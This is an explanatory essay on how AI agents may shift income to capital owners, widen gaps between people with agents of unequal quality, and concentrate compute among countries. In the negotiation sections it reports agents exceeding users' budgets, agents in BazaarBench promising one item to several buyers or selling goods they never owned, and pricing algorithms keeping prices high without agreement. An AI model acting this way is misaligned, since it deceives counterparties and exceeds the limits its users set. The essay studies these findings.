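Some buyers may want a human to do the work even if a machine can do it equally well. Trammell examines this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). In his example, a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human work L is

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

In this example, machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human work, but each extra unit adds less than the last, and prices reflect what one more unit adds. If the amount of human work (L) stays at 1 and the amount of machine-made goods (K) is also 1, buyers spend about 9% of their money on human work. That share rises to 52% when K reaches 5 and 99% when K reaches 10. By then, people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing, while human work is as scarce as before.

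Trammell nevertheless doubts that this will keep the labour share high. Buyers may never have enough of some things machines can provide, such as weapons that must outmatch a rival's, or extra years of life. Human services also take the buyer's time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi might not take one with a driver even if it were free. Even a high labour share would do little for most people if a few famous musicians earned most of the remaining wages.

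### The US labour share in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, workers in US businesses outside farming received 52.7% of output, the lowest level since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

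AI cannot have caused most of the decline in US workers' share of national income. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) includes a chart showing that the share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Barr dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to automation, weaker bargaining power and changes in how businesses record their income.

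It is harder to say whether AI caused the latest drop in the labour share. The economist Brent Neiman considers technological change a leading possible explanation for the rapid decline over five recent quarters. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, finds no decline since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 after correcting for customs duties, which raise the measured value of output although the money goes to the government. If workers receive 60 and owners 40, a new duty of 2 lowers the labour share from 60% to 58.8% without making owners any richer. US tariffs rose sharply in 2025, so people could easily mistake their effect on the labour share for an effect of AI.

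Duties do not explain everything. Profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so owners did gain. Over the same period, output per hour in businesses outside farming rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation. But this pattern can arise without AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains so far predate AI. New York Fed economists found in Liberty Street Economics (2026) that the decline in workers' share of income since the pandemic resembles earlier declines in how it follows the business cycle and in how much of it comes from activity shifting between industries.

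AI may therefore have contributed to the most recent fall, but nobody has isolated its effect. Although the American figures are consistent with the task model, they are not good evidence that agents have begun to shift income to owners.

### Young workers and the skill gap

If agents are replacing people on a large scale, employment should be falling in the jobs agents do best. In July 2026, Barr saw little evidence of job losses across the economy, but some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations.

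*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The result held among workers within the same firm, so struggling companies are unlikely to explain it. But technology companies hired unusually many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Both could have hurt junior programmers more than senior ones.

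Experiments with AI assistants had suggested that inexperienced workers would benefit most. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave college-educated professionals short writing assignments. With AI, they finished 40% faster and the quality of their work rose by 18%. Those who had done worst without it improved most. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support staff resolved about 15% more problems per hour with an AI assistant. Most of the gain went to less experienced and less skilled staff. The best staff worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

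These studies measured what a person and an AI produce together. Suppose a novice's work scores 40 out of 100 and an expert's scores 80. With an AI assistant, they score 70 and 85, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 15. Now suppose an agent scores 75 by itself. An employer no longer has a reason to pay the novice, whose work with the assistant is worse than the agent's. The expert can still improve on the agent's work, so a small difference in skill now determines who has a job. The expert may also be able to supervise ten agents at once, and their judgment would then affect ten times as much output.

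The weak hiring of young workers fits this account, since inexperienced people gained most from assistants and seem to have suffered most in exposed occupations. This evidence is indirect, though, because the payroll data do not show which employers used AI, or whether they used it as an assistant or to do whole jobs. The experiments with writers and support staff also predate agents that can complete a week's work.

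Another reason agents could favour skilled people is that workers with more education are more likely to use AI. In the Federal Reserve's latest household survey, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with no more than a high-school education. Barr expects basic coding jobs to disappear while expert programmers come to oversee coding agents, but he adds that people who cannot code will also be able to turn ideas into working programs. A plumber who could never afford an accountant or a web developer might gain more from agents than a well-paid programmer does, especially if plumbing is hard to automate.

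### From income to political power

If owners receive a larger share of income, they can use it to gain political influence. In the task model, if workers and owners each gave 1% of their income to political campaigns, workers' share of donations would fall from 60% to 30%, even though they gave as much as before. Real donations are much more concentrated. Adam Bonica and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the 0.01% of voting-age Americans who donated the most gave over 40% of campaign contributions in 2012, up from 10% to 15% in the 1980s. Candidates often lose elections despite outspending their opponents. Money probably has more influence on rules that few voters follow, which could include the tax treatment of data centres.

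Governments also pay attention to the people who fund them. Suppose wages are taxed at 30% and owners' income at 15%. Before agents take over the three extra tasks, workers pay 0.18 of the 0.24 in revenue, or 75%. Afterwards they still pay 0.18, but revenue has risen to 0.39, so their share is 46%. The government collects more, although revenue has fallen from 24% of output to 19.5%. It also has more reason to worry that owners will invest elsewhere and less need to bargain with workers, much as a state funded by oil has less need to bargain with its citizens.

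The power workers gain from striking depends less directly on the labour share. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports along the US East and Gulf coasts for three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years. Their wages are a tiny part of national income, but ships could not unload without their work. Even with a labour share of 0.3, people who do the last few essential tasks left to humans could have enormous bargaining power, while anyone whose job an agent can take over immediately would have almost none. The dockworkers understood this, so they also demanded limits on automated cranes.

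Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive labour losing its economic value. They argue that power can also come from being able to cause destruction, and that AI might spread this ability widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. They think that, with some imagination, a society could give people enough of this power to demand a say without endangering everyone. This part of their essay is weak, because a threat to release a virus would give the government a strong reason to restrict everyone's freedom. A strike, by contrast, can stop production without killing anyone and end when the two sides agree.

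### Taxes and wider ownership

A larger income gives owners more power only if they keep it. In the task model, workers earn 0.6 of the 2 units of output in wages and would need 1.2 to regain their old 60% share. The government could give them the other 0.6 by taxing the owners' 1.4 at about 43%. Owners would still have 0.8, twice what they had before. Workers would receive the same amount without any tax if they owned about 43% of the capital.

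The calculation assumes that the tax does not reduce output. Albrecht argues that while people still work, taxing capital hurts them, because owners invest less, leaving workers with fewer machines to make them productive. He thinks the features of AI that Trammell and Patel emphasise would make this worse. Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would slow growth, and would slow it even more in a fully automated economy than it does today. They consider it worthwhile because they see almost no other way to limit inequality. The harm to wages matters less as fewer people depend on them, so the case for taxing capital grows stronger as the labour share falls.

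Collecting the tax could become harder at the same time. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If the investor earns 5% a year and reinvests all of it in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade. At 100% a year, this takes less than a year. Factories that need no local workers can also go almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to coordinate, but they recognise that a tax haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

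A land tax would do less damage because owners cannot move land abroad. But land and other natural resources currently earn only about 5% of income, too little to offset a large shift towards capital. Taxing large inheritances, which Trammell and Patel also favour, would do less damage too, because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves. Around half of what people leave is money they did not live long enough to spend.

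Restrepo suggests either paying everyone a universal income or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. Alaska has done something similar with oil since 1982, when its state investment fund first paid every resident a dividend. But in 2016, with oil revenue low, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Residents had no individual claim to the fund's assets, and the only thing they could withhold from the government to stop the cut was their votes.

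People who own shares outright have a legal claim that is harder to cancel, and some say in how companies behave. Giving everyone shares would still leave them out of many of the fastest-growing AI companies, which are private and open mainly to large investors. Private firms held 19% of US corporate capital when Trammell and Patel wrote their essay, up from 8% in 2000. They propose making it easier for companies to go public and for small savers to pool their money. Either reform would be easier to win while employers still need workers, because a strike for a share of the profits would still cost employers money.

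## What happens when people are represented by agents of unequal quality

People who keep their jobs can still lose money if other people's AI agents negotiate better than theirs. Sharp and colleagues divide agentic inequality into differences in availability (whether someone can use an agent at all), quality (how good the agent is) and quantity (how many agents they can run).

To use an agent that is on sale, a person has to be able to afford it and know how to give it goals, and other companies have to let it use their services. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that many websites treat a customer's agent like a malicious bot, and that Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent. If a shop blocks outside agents, customers have to search by hand or use the shop's own agent, which may favour the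 shop.

An agent's quality includes its reasoning, speed, reliability and access to tools. An agent that reasons well but can't use a booking system can only give advice. Disposition matters too, since an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Having more agents can partly make up for lower quality, because several limited agents sometimes outperform a single better one, especially if they use different models and tools.

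Unlike a website that lists car prices, an agent decides for its user when to accept an offer, and the other side's agent may be trying to exploit its mistakes. Sharp and colleagues add that people with few alternatives will probably depend on their agents most, so they will suffer most when an agent performs badly or stops working.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the best test so far of whether a better agent gets its user a better deal, because it involved real people and their possessions. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person had $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised items, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting them again.

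Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know this until they completed a survey about the results.

In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus closed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Opus also sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are large, since the median price was $12 and the mean about $20. In one case, the same person sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

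The difference in the number of deals is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The price differences are less certain (p = 0.03 for sellers and 0.015 for buyers). Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own deals, so Opus may have got better prices partly by finding keener buyers. Items offered by Opus were also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

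People hardly noticed the disadvantage of having a weaker agent. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Satisfaction did not differ significantly either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had, a split that could easily be due to chance. The disadvantage is hard to notice because someone who gets $38 for an old bike can't see that another agent would have got $65.

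Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether it sold an item. It also didn't significantly affect prices, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave this instruction. If this holds elsewhere, people can't make up for having a weak agent by telling it to be tougher.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading cheap items with colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice. Agents working for companies that want to maximise profit might exploit a weak opponent much more. Nobody lost money by having Haiku, because Anthropic carried out deals only from a market in which everyone had Opus.

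### Simulated negotiations

Simulations can cover more expensive purchases. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and homes from a set of 100 real products. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. When DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, negotiated with one of three weaker models, the weaker model on average paid 1% to 2% more as the buyer, or received 7% to 14% less as the seller, than DeepSeek-R1 did when negotiating with itself. These averages mostly reflect the homes, which cost far more than the other products.

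Weak agents also made mistakes that had little to do with bargaining skill. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went over its user's budget in about 12% of cases. Some buyer agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the retail price. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone when its user wanted to spend $500. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, said he would not trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase.

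Some of those models were already old in 2025. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine mostly newer models. A buyer and a seller had to agree on the size and price of an order, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini when the roles were reversed.

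| Study | Effect of a weaker agent on a buyer | Effect of a weaker agent on a seller |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pays $2.45 more (12% of the mean price) | Gets $2.68 less (13% of the mean price) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Pays 1–2% more | Gets 7–14% less |
| Liang and Xu, against GPT-5.2 | Share of the gains falls from 37.9% to 35.2% | Share of the gains falls from 62.1% to 47.7% |

In both simulations, sellers lost much more than buyers did from having a weak agent. People are sellers when they look for work or trade in a car, so a weak agent might do more harm in a salary negotiation than in a supermarket, although neither simulation tested this.

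Liang and Xu found that who gets the better deal can be predicted more reliably from a model's maker than from its capability. When the best models from three companies negotiated with each other, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27% of the gains as a seller, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. Since these tests used only each company's best model, they don't show that a weak model from one company could beat a strong one from another.

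Patience had the largest effect. Liang and Xu told each agent how much both sides would lose from delay. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67% of the gains when the seller was in more of a hurry, and 26% when the buyer was. Bargaining aggressively doesn't change what someone loses by waiting, which may explain why instructions to do so made little difference in Project Deal. A tenant who needs a flat by Friday is in a weak position, and even an excellent agent can only try to hide this from the landlord.

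Some advantages that help human negotiators may not help agents. In tests of five models, *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that the side with more information got less of the gains. This would favour customers, because companies usually know more about their products than customers do. But the benefit to customers may not last, because companies can train their agents to bargain better. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), training a fairly small model raised its share of the gains as a seller from about 5% to 70%. Small, cheap agents can therefore become good negotiators, but companies have more money than their customers to pay for the training.

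### What a 2% disadvantage costs a household

Small price differences can add up when a household's agent overpays on every purchase. Suppose a good agent would negotiate a household's rent, insurance and shopping for a total of $20,000 a year, and a weaker one always pays 2% more. The household with the weaker agent loses $400 a year. If it could invest that money at 5% a year instead, it would have almost $27,000 more after 30 years.

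With the 12% disadvantage from Project Deal, the household would lose $2,400 a year. This estimate is probably too high, because grocery prices are less negotiable than the price of a second-hand bike.

If the better agent costs $20 a month more, or $240 a year, the household above would save $400 by upgrading and end up $160 better off. A poorer household that spends only $8,000 a year through its agent would save $160 and end up $80 worse off, so it is right to keep the weaker agent, even though it will continue to pay higher prices. At a 2% disadvantage, upgrading is worthwhile only for households that spend more than $12,000 a year through an agent.

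These sums apply only if the disadvantage stays constant, and competition might reduce it. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, a buyer could not go to another shop. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, argues that agents will greatly reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and buying. If a weak agent can ask 50 shops for a price, a shop that overcharges it will lose the sale. Competition protects buyers less if the sellers' software avoids undercutting rivals. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

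### Help that only the rich could afford

Agents could also reduce inequality by giving everyone the kind of help that rich people already buy. Pattison and colleagues mention lawyers, consultants, brokers and personal assistants. For people who currently have no such help, even a mediocre agent could be a large improvement.

The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel estimates that in US eviction cases, about 4% of tenants have a lawyer, compared with 83% of landlords. A tenant with no representation could gain a lot from an ordinary agent, while a landlord who already has a lawyer may gain little from an excellent one. If the landlord has broken the rules on giving notice, for example, pointing this out may win the case for the tenant, however good the landlord's agent is.

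According to KFF, a health policy organisation, insurers on the US federal marketplace HealthCare.gov denied about a fifth of claims in 2023. Patients appealed against fewer than 1% of these denials, but insurers reversed their decision in 44% of the appeals. Those who didn't appeal probably had weaker cases on average, but many may have given up money they were owed because appealing was too much work. An agent could write the appeal in minutes. Insurers could respond by using agents to reject appeals, so patients would still need someone independent to review the decision.

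Agents could also help people bargain together. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that a factory's owners want to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition and name a price for accepting the pollution. Today, organising so many people would cost more than most of them could hope to gain. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, expects legal work that now costs $10,000 to cost pennies.

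Equally good agents can remove the disadvantage of not having a lawyer, but they would not make deals equal when one side is poor. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might accept a low price from a factory for the right to pollute because the farmer needs cash now. The farmer's agent could be as good as the factory's and still recommend accepting for that reason.

### Cheaper agents and better opponents

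Good agents are quickly becoming cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At this rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, which range from 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year depending on the test and the level of performance. None of these figures directly measures the price of bargaining skill.

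People may not need to rent a good agent. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the best models overall. But if the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's recent results suggest, a year-old agent can handle tasks only about a tenth as long as the newest one can, and this gap could persist even if prices keep falling rapidly.

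Whether the gap matters depends on what an agent is doing. When two agents haggle over a price, one side's gain is the other's loss. Project Deal's estimates imply that if both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by only 23 cents ($2.68 − $2.45). Both would have paid for a better agent without getting a noticeably better price, and the company that sells the agents would gain most. Each side still has a reason to switch, because otherwise it will lose about $2.50 to an opponent who does.

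Better agents can also help both sides. In Liang and Xu's tests of models negotiating with copies of themselves, each company's best model achieved 98.9% of the possible gains on average, compared with 91.0% for the weakest models. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side, despite instructions not to. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the best ones.

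A cheap but competent agent is therefore worth having even if the other side's agent is better. It avoids the most expensive mistakes, and GPT-5-mini gave up less than 3 percentage points of the gains when it bought from GPT-5.2. Most of the benefit for shoppers probably comes from replacing a bad agent with a decent one, and falling prices make this possible for nearly everyone. Falling prices help less when only one person can win. If ten people apply for the same flat, an agent slightly worse than a rival's may get its user nothing.

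### Public agents, quality labels and matching

Krier suggests that governments or charities could provide basic agents to people who can't afford them, much as courts provide public defenders. People could instead receive vouchers to spend on an agent of their choice. Sharp and colleagues discuss a similar idea, "universal basic agency", which would entitle everyone to an agent good enough to be really useful, even if other people have better ones. Liang and Xu's results support setting such a minimum standard, since the worst mistakes almost disappeared in mid-range models.

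A government that runs the agents would have a conflict of interest whenever someone wanted to challenge a government decision, such as the refusal of a disability benefit. Sharp and colleagues also warn that relying on a single provider could weaken competition and make it hard to switch. Vouchers avoid both problems, but users would still have to choose a good agent, and Project Deal suggests that they can't judge an agent's quality from their own results.

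Independent tests could help people choose an agent, but a single score for each would be misleading. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got 91% of the gains, and Qwen3-Max did badly as a seller against other companies' models. A useful label would give separate results for buying and selling against several opponents, and testers would have to update it whenever the model changed.

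If a label shows that an agent is weak, its user can replace it, but sellers who see the label also know whom to overcharge. Even revealing that someone is using AI can put them at a disadvantage. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play a game in groups of three, where any two players could agree on how to divide 12 points. Every player was human, but the screen presented some of them to the others as AI. In mixed groups, these players earned about 18% less, mainly because they got worse terms in the deals they made.

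Describing the AI as acting for a human did not clearly reduce this penalty. If rich people kept their human lawyers while everyone else relied on agents, a rule requiring agents to identify themselves could therefore increase inequality. The rule would still be useful, because websites otherwise can't distinguish a customer's agent from a malicious bot. Where people can normally browse anonymously, Pattison and colleagues would let an agent show that it has a user's permission without revealing who the user is.

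Pattison and colleagues mention another proposal: giving agents credentials so that they deal only with others of similar ability. This could work in a large market for second-hand goods, where a buyer with a weak agent can choose among many sellers. It would not help a tenant whose landlord has a strong agent, unless the landlord had to use a weaker one. Companies would also have a reason to make their agents seem weaker than they are. The money-losing contracts in Liang and Xu's tests mostly came from weak models negotiating with copies of themselves, so equal ability does not prevent bad deals.

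Giving everyone an equally capable agent does not prevent cheating. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents and told 20 of them to exploit the others. Those 20 agents' average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly because they sold things they had never owned. Under ordinary instructions, all five models they tested also tried to promise the same item to several buyers. In a market like this, people with honest agents can lose to people with dishonest ones of the same ability.

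*AI Mediators* (2026) argues that someone should mediate the design of agents to promote goals such as fairness, but companies that profit from tough negotiators have little reason to volunteer. Simple checks outside the agent may be easier to introduce. A marketplace could reserve an item as soon as the seller accepts an offer, which would stop an agent from selling it twice. A bank could refuse any payment above a limit set by the user, which would have blocked the $900 iPhone purchase no matter which agent had agreed to it.

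## How unequal access to computing power and models divides countries

AI agents run on chips, and most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Other countries may therefore have to pay whatever American companies charge, lose access during a political dispute, or fall further behind each year. A bank can stop a weak agent from overspending, but it can't help if a foreign company stops providing the agent.

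### Chips as a workforce

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that advanced AI chips may come to determine how powerful a nation is. In the past, a country's influence rested on its wealth and population size. If many capable AI agents can rival a skilled workforce, a country can buy chips instead of raising and educating workers, "effectively turning capital into labor". Its power would then depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

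Suppose one chip can run five agents at once, and each does as much per hour as an office worker. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, so it does the work of 4.2 people, and the chip does the work of 21. A country with 5 million workers and 1 million chips would have the equivalent of 21 million extra office workers. If a better model needed half as much computing power, the same chips would do the work of 42 million.

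These invented numbers overstate the benefit, because few countries could use 21 million more office workers. Agents can design a bridge in an afternoon, but people still have to build it, so each extra chip adds less once physical work becomes the bottleneck. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a country's population would matter less and its money more, as with autonomous weapons.

A country can also rent chips instead of owning them. Japan became one of the richest countries while importing almost all its oil, so a country without chips may do well if it can buy AI services at a reasonable price. This is less certain when chips are scarce. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that manufacturers can't keep up with demand, which gives the United States more influence over who gets chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* is a forecast, and nobody has yet shown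 that countries with more chips are gaining proportionally more power over others.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China had 15%, but the data covered only 10–20% of global capacity. In October 2026, Epoch released broader estimates using customs records, summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*. By these estimates, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

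The two estimates of the American share use different methods, so the share has not necessarily fallen since 2025. The newer data suggest it is rising. The United States received 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of their computing power, so its average chip is a little over half as powerful as the world average.

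Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

| What Epoch AI measured | American share | Chinese share |
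|---|---|---|
| Location of AI clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Location of compute added since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Ownership, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | Just over 5% |

Epoch's ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, but Google's stock of AI chips has probably grown a lot since then. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Not all of them are for Google, since Anthropic also planned to buy large numbers this year.

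Smuggling may explain much of the difference between China's 5% share by ownership and its 10% share by location. If Google's 5 million H100s were a quarter of the total, the world had about 20 million, and Chinese companies legally owned about 1 million. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought another 660,000 into China by the end of 2025, which would raise its share to about 8%.

A company can use chips that it doesn't own and that are in another country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and that American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company, Malaysia can tax and inspect the data centre, the American company can end the contract, and the Chinese company decides what the chips do while the contract lasts.

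The same distinction applies to the rest of the supply chain, which *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides into 137 elements. Swiss companies have a position in nine of them, but only one of those nine activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing, but Vietnamese companies have a position in only one. Liu and Turobov point out that hosting a company's headquarters or a factory is not enough to give a government control.

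### Profits and taxes that go abroad

A country that imports AI can become richer while its government collects less tax. Suppose an insurer pays its call-centre staff $100 million a year and replaces them with AI agents from a foreign company for $40 million. The insurer's profits rise by $60 million. The country gains if the former staff earn more than $40 million in new jobs. But if wages are taxed at 25% and profits at 20%, the government needs them to earn at least $52 million to collect as much as before.

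Whether the country gains or loses depends heavily on the price of the agents. If the foreign company could charge $90 million, it would keep most of the savings, and the country would lose unless the former staff found new jobs paying at least 90% of their old wages. Competition between AI companies therefore protects importing countries as well as individual customers.

Countries that export office work could lose more. If an American insurer replaces a call centre in the Philippines with AI agents, the insurer keeps the savings and pays an AI company, probably also in the United States, for the agents. Workers in the Philippines lose wages that used to come from abroad. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that countries relying on call centres and back-office services already face growing pressure from automation.

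*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research organisation, recommends that countries host data centres partly so that they can tax them. It estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre full of new chips brings in nearly $200 million a month. But a foreign owner keeps most of the profit, and about 80% of the construction budget goes on computer equipment, which few countries make. Even China earns little from AI so far. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

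### American chip controls on China

The United States has tried to slow China's progress in AI by cutting off its supply of chips. In October 2022, it banned exports of the most advanced ones, and Nvidia began designing weaker chips that it could still sell there. In April 2025, the US government restricted the best of these, the H20, as well. It relented in July, after trade talks in which it sought more rare-earth magnets from China. In December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip.

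By November 2026, the Chinese government was less eager to buy Nvidia's chips. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong that month because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Beijing may want Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, which overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute during the pause in H20 sales. A temporary restriction on chip sales can thus help create a competitor that remains after the restriction ends.

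Huawei is still far from replacing Nvidia. Epoch expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese companies have found other ways to get American chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that all chips smuggled up to the end of 2025 were equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. It also notes that US rules generally permit Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries.

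American export controls on chips have probably limited the amount of AI China can run more than the quality of its best models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which came close to the best American models in late 2024, on only about 2,000 weakened Nvidia chips. But a company needs far more chips to run millions of agents than to train one good model. If countries come to rely on AI agents for labor, a chip shortage will hurt China more than it has so far.

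#### Retaliation and lost customers

China can retaliate. It has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy originate there, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). This may explain why magnets came up in talks about chips. But Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, so a complete break would probably hurt China more.

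Most countries have no rare earths to withhold as leverage, and a company can cut off a model or a cloud service much faster than a government can stop shipments of chips. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara said it had lost access to its own data and went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. India had not imposed the sanctions, but they still disrupted one of its largest refiners. A similar cutoff would do more harm to a country whose hospitals and tax offices relied on foreign AI agents.

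Cutting off customers also encourages them to find other suppliers. When OpenAI blocked developers in China from using its models in July 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies immediately offered to help them switch. A supplier may therefore keep its power longer by threatening a cut-off than by carrying one out.

### Whether a lead in compute keeps growing

A country with more compute can build better models, which attract customers whose money pays for more chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that better models help engineers develop the next generation, and that data centres may attract talented researchers.

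Epoch's figures do not yet show the American lead in compute growing without limit. If the United States keeps receiving 78% of new compute, its share of the total will approach 78% and stay there. The United States has about 7.2 times as much compute as China, and new global capacity doubles every nine months. If China's compute doubled at the same rate, it would reach today's American level in about 26 months. The absolute difference would keep doubling, but China would stay about 26 months behind.

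The delay would matter more if growth kept accelerating, as in MacAskill's example. But countries that are behind can read published research, hire experienced engineers and train their models on the output of better ones, so a two-year lead in compute has not produced an equally long lead in models.

Rivals might attack a country that seemed about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, including a military one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of deterrence through mutual assured destruction. The threat of such attacks might prevent any one country from dominating the others, but only great powers could credibly make it. Other countries would depend on whatever balance the great powers reached.

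### Small AI in poorer countries

The World Bank argues that poorer countries don't need to compete for the largest models. It recommends that they adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local needs, and only later try to advance the technology themselves. It particularly favours "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work over text messages, voice calls and basic phones, even where electricity and internet access are limited.

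Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana changed their plans when they received AI weather forecasts. Some spent up to a third more on their farms, and others saved as much as $560. Kenya's courts use AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, which has helped reduce a large backlog. Such expertise is scarce in many poor countries, so even a modest tool can be valuable.

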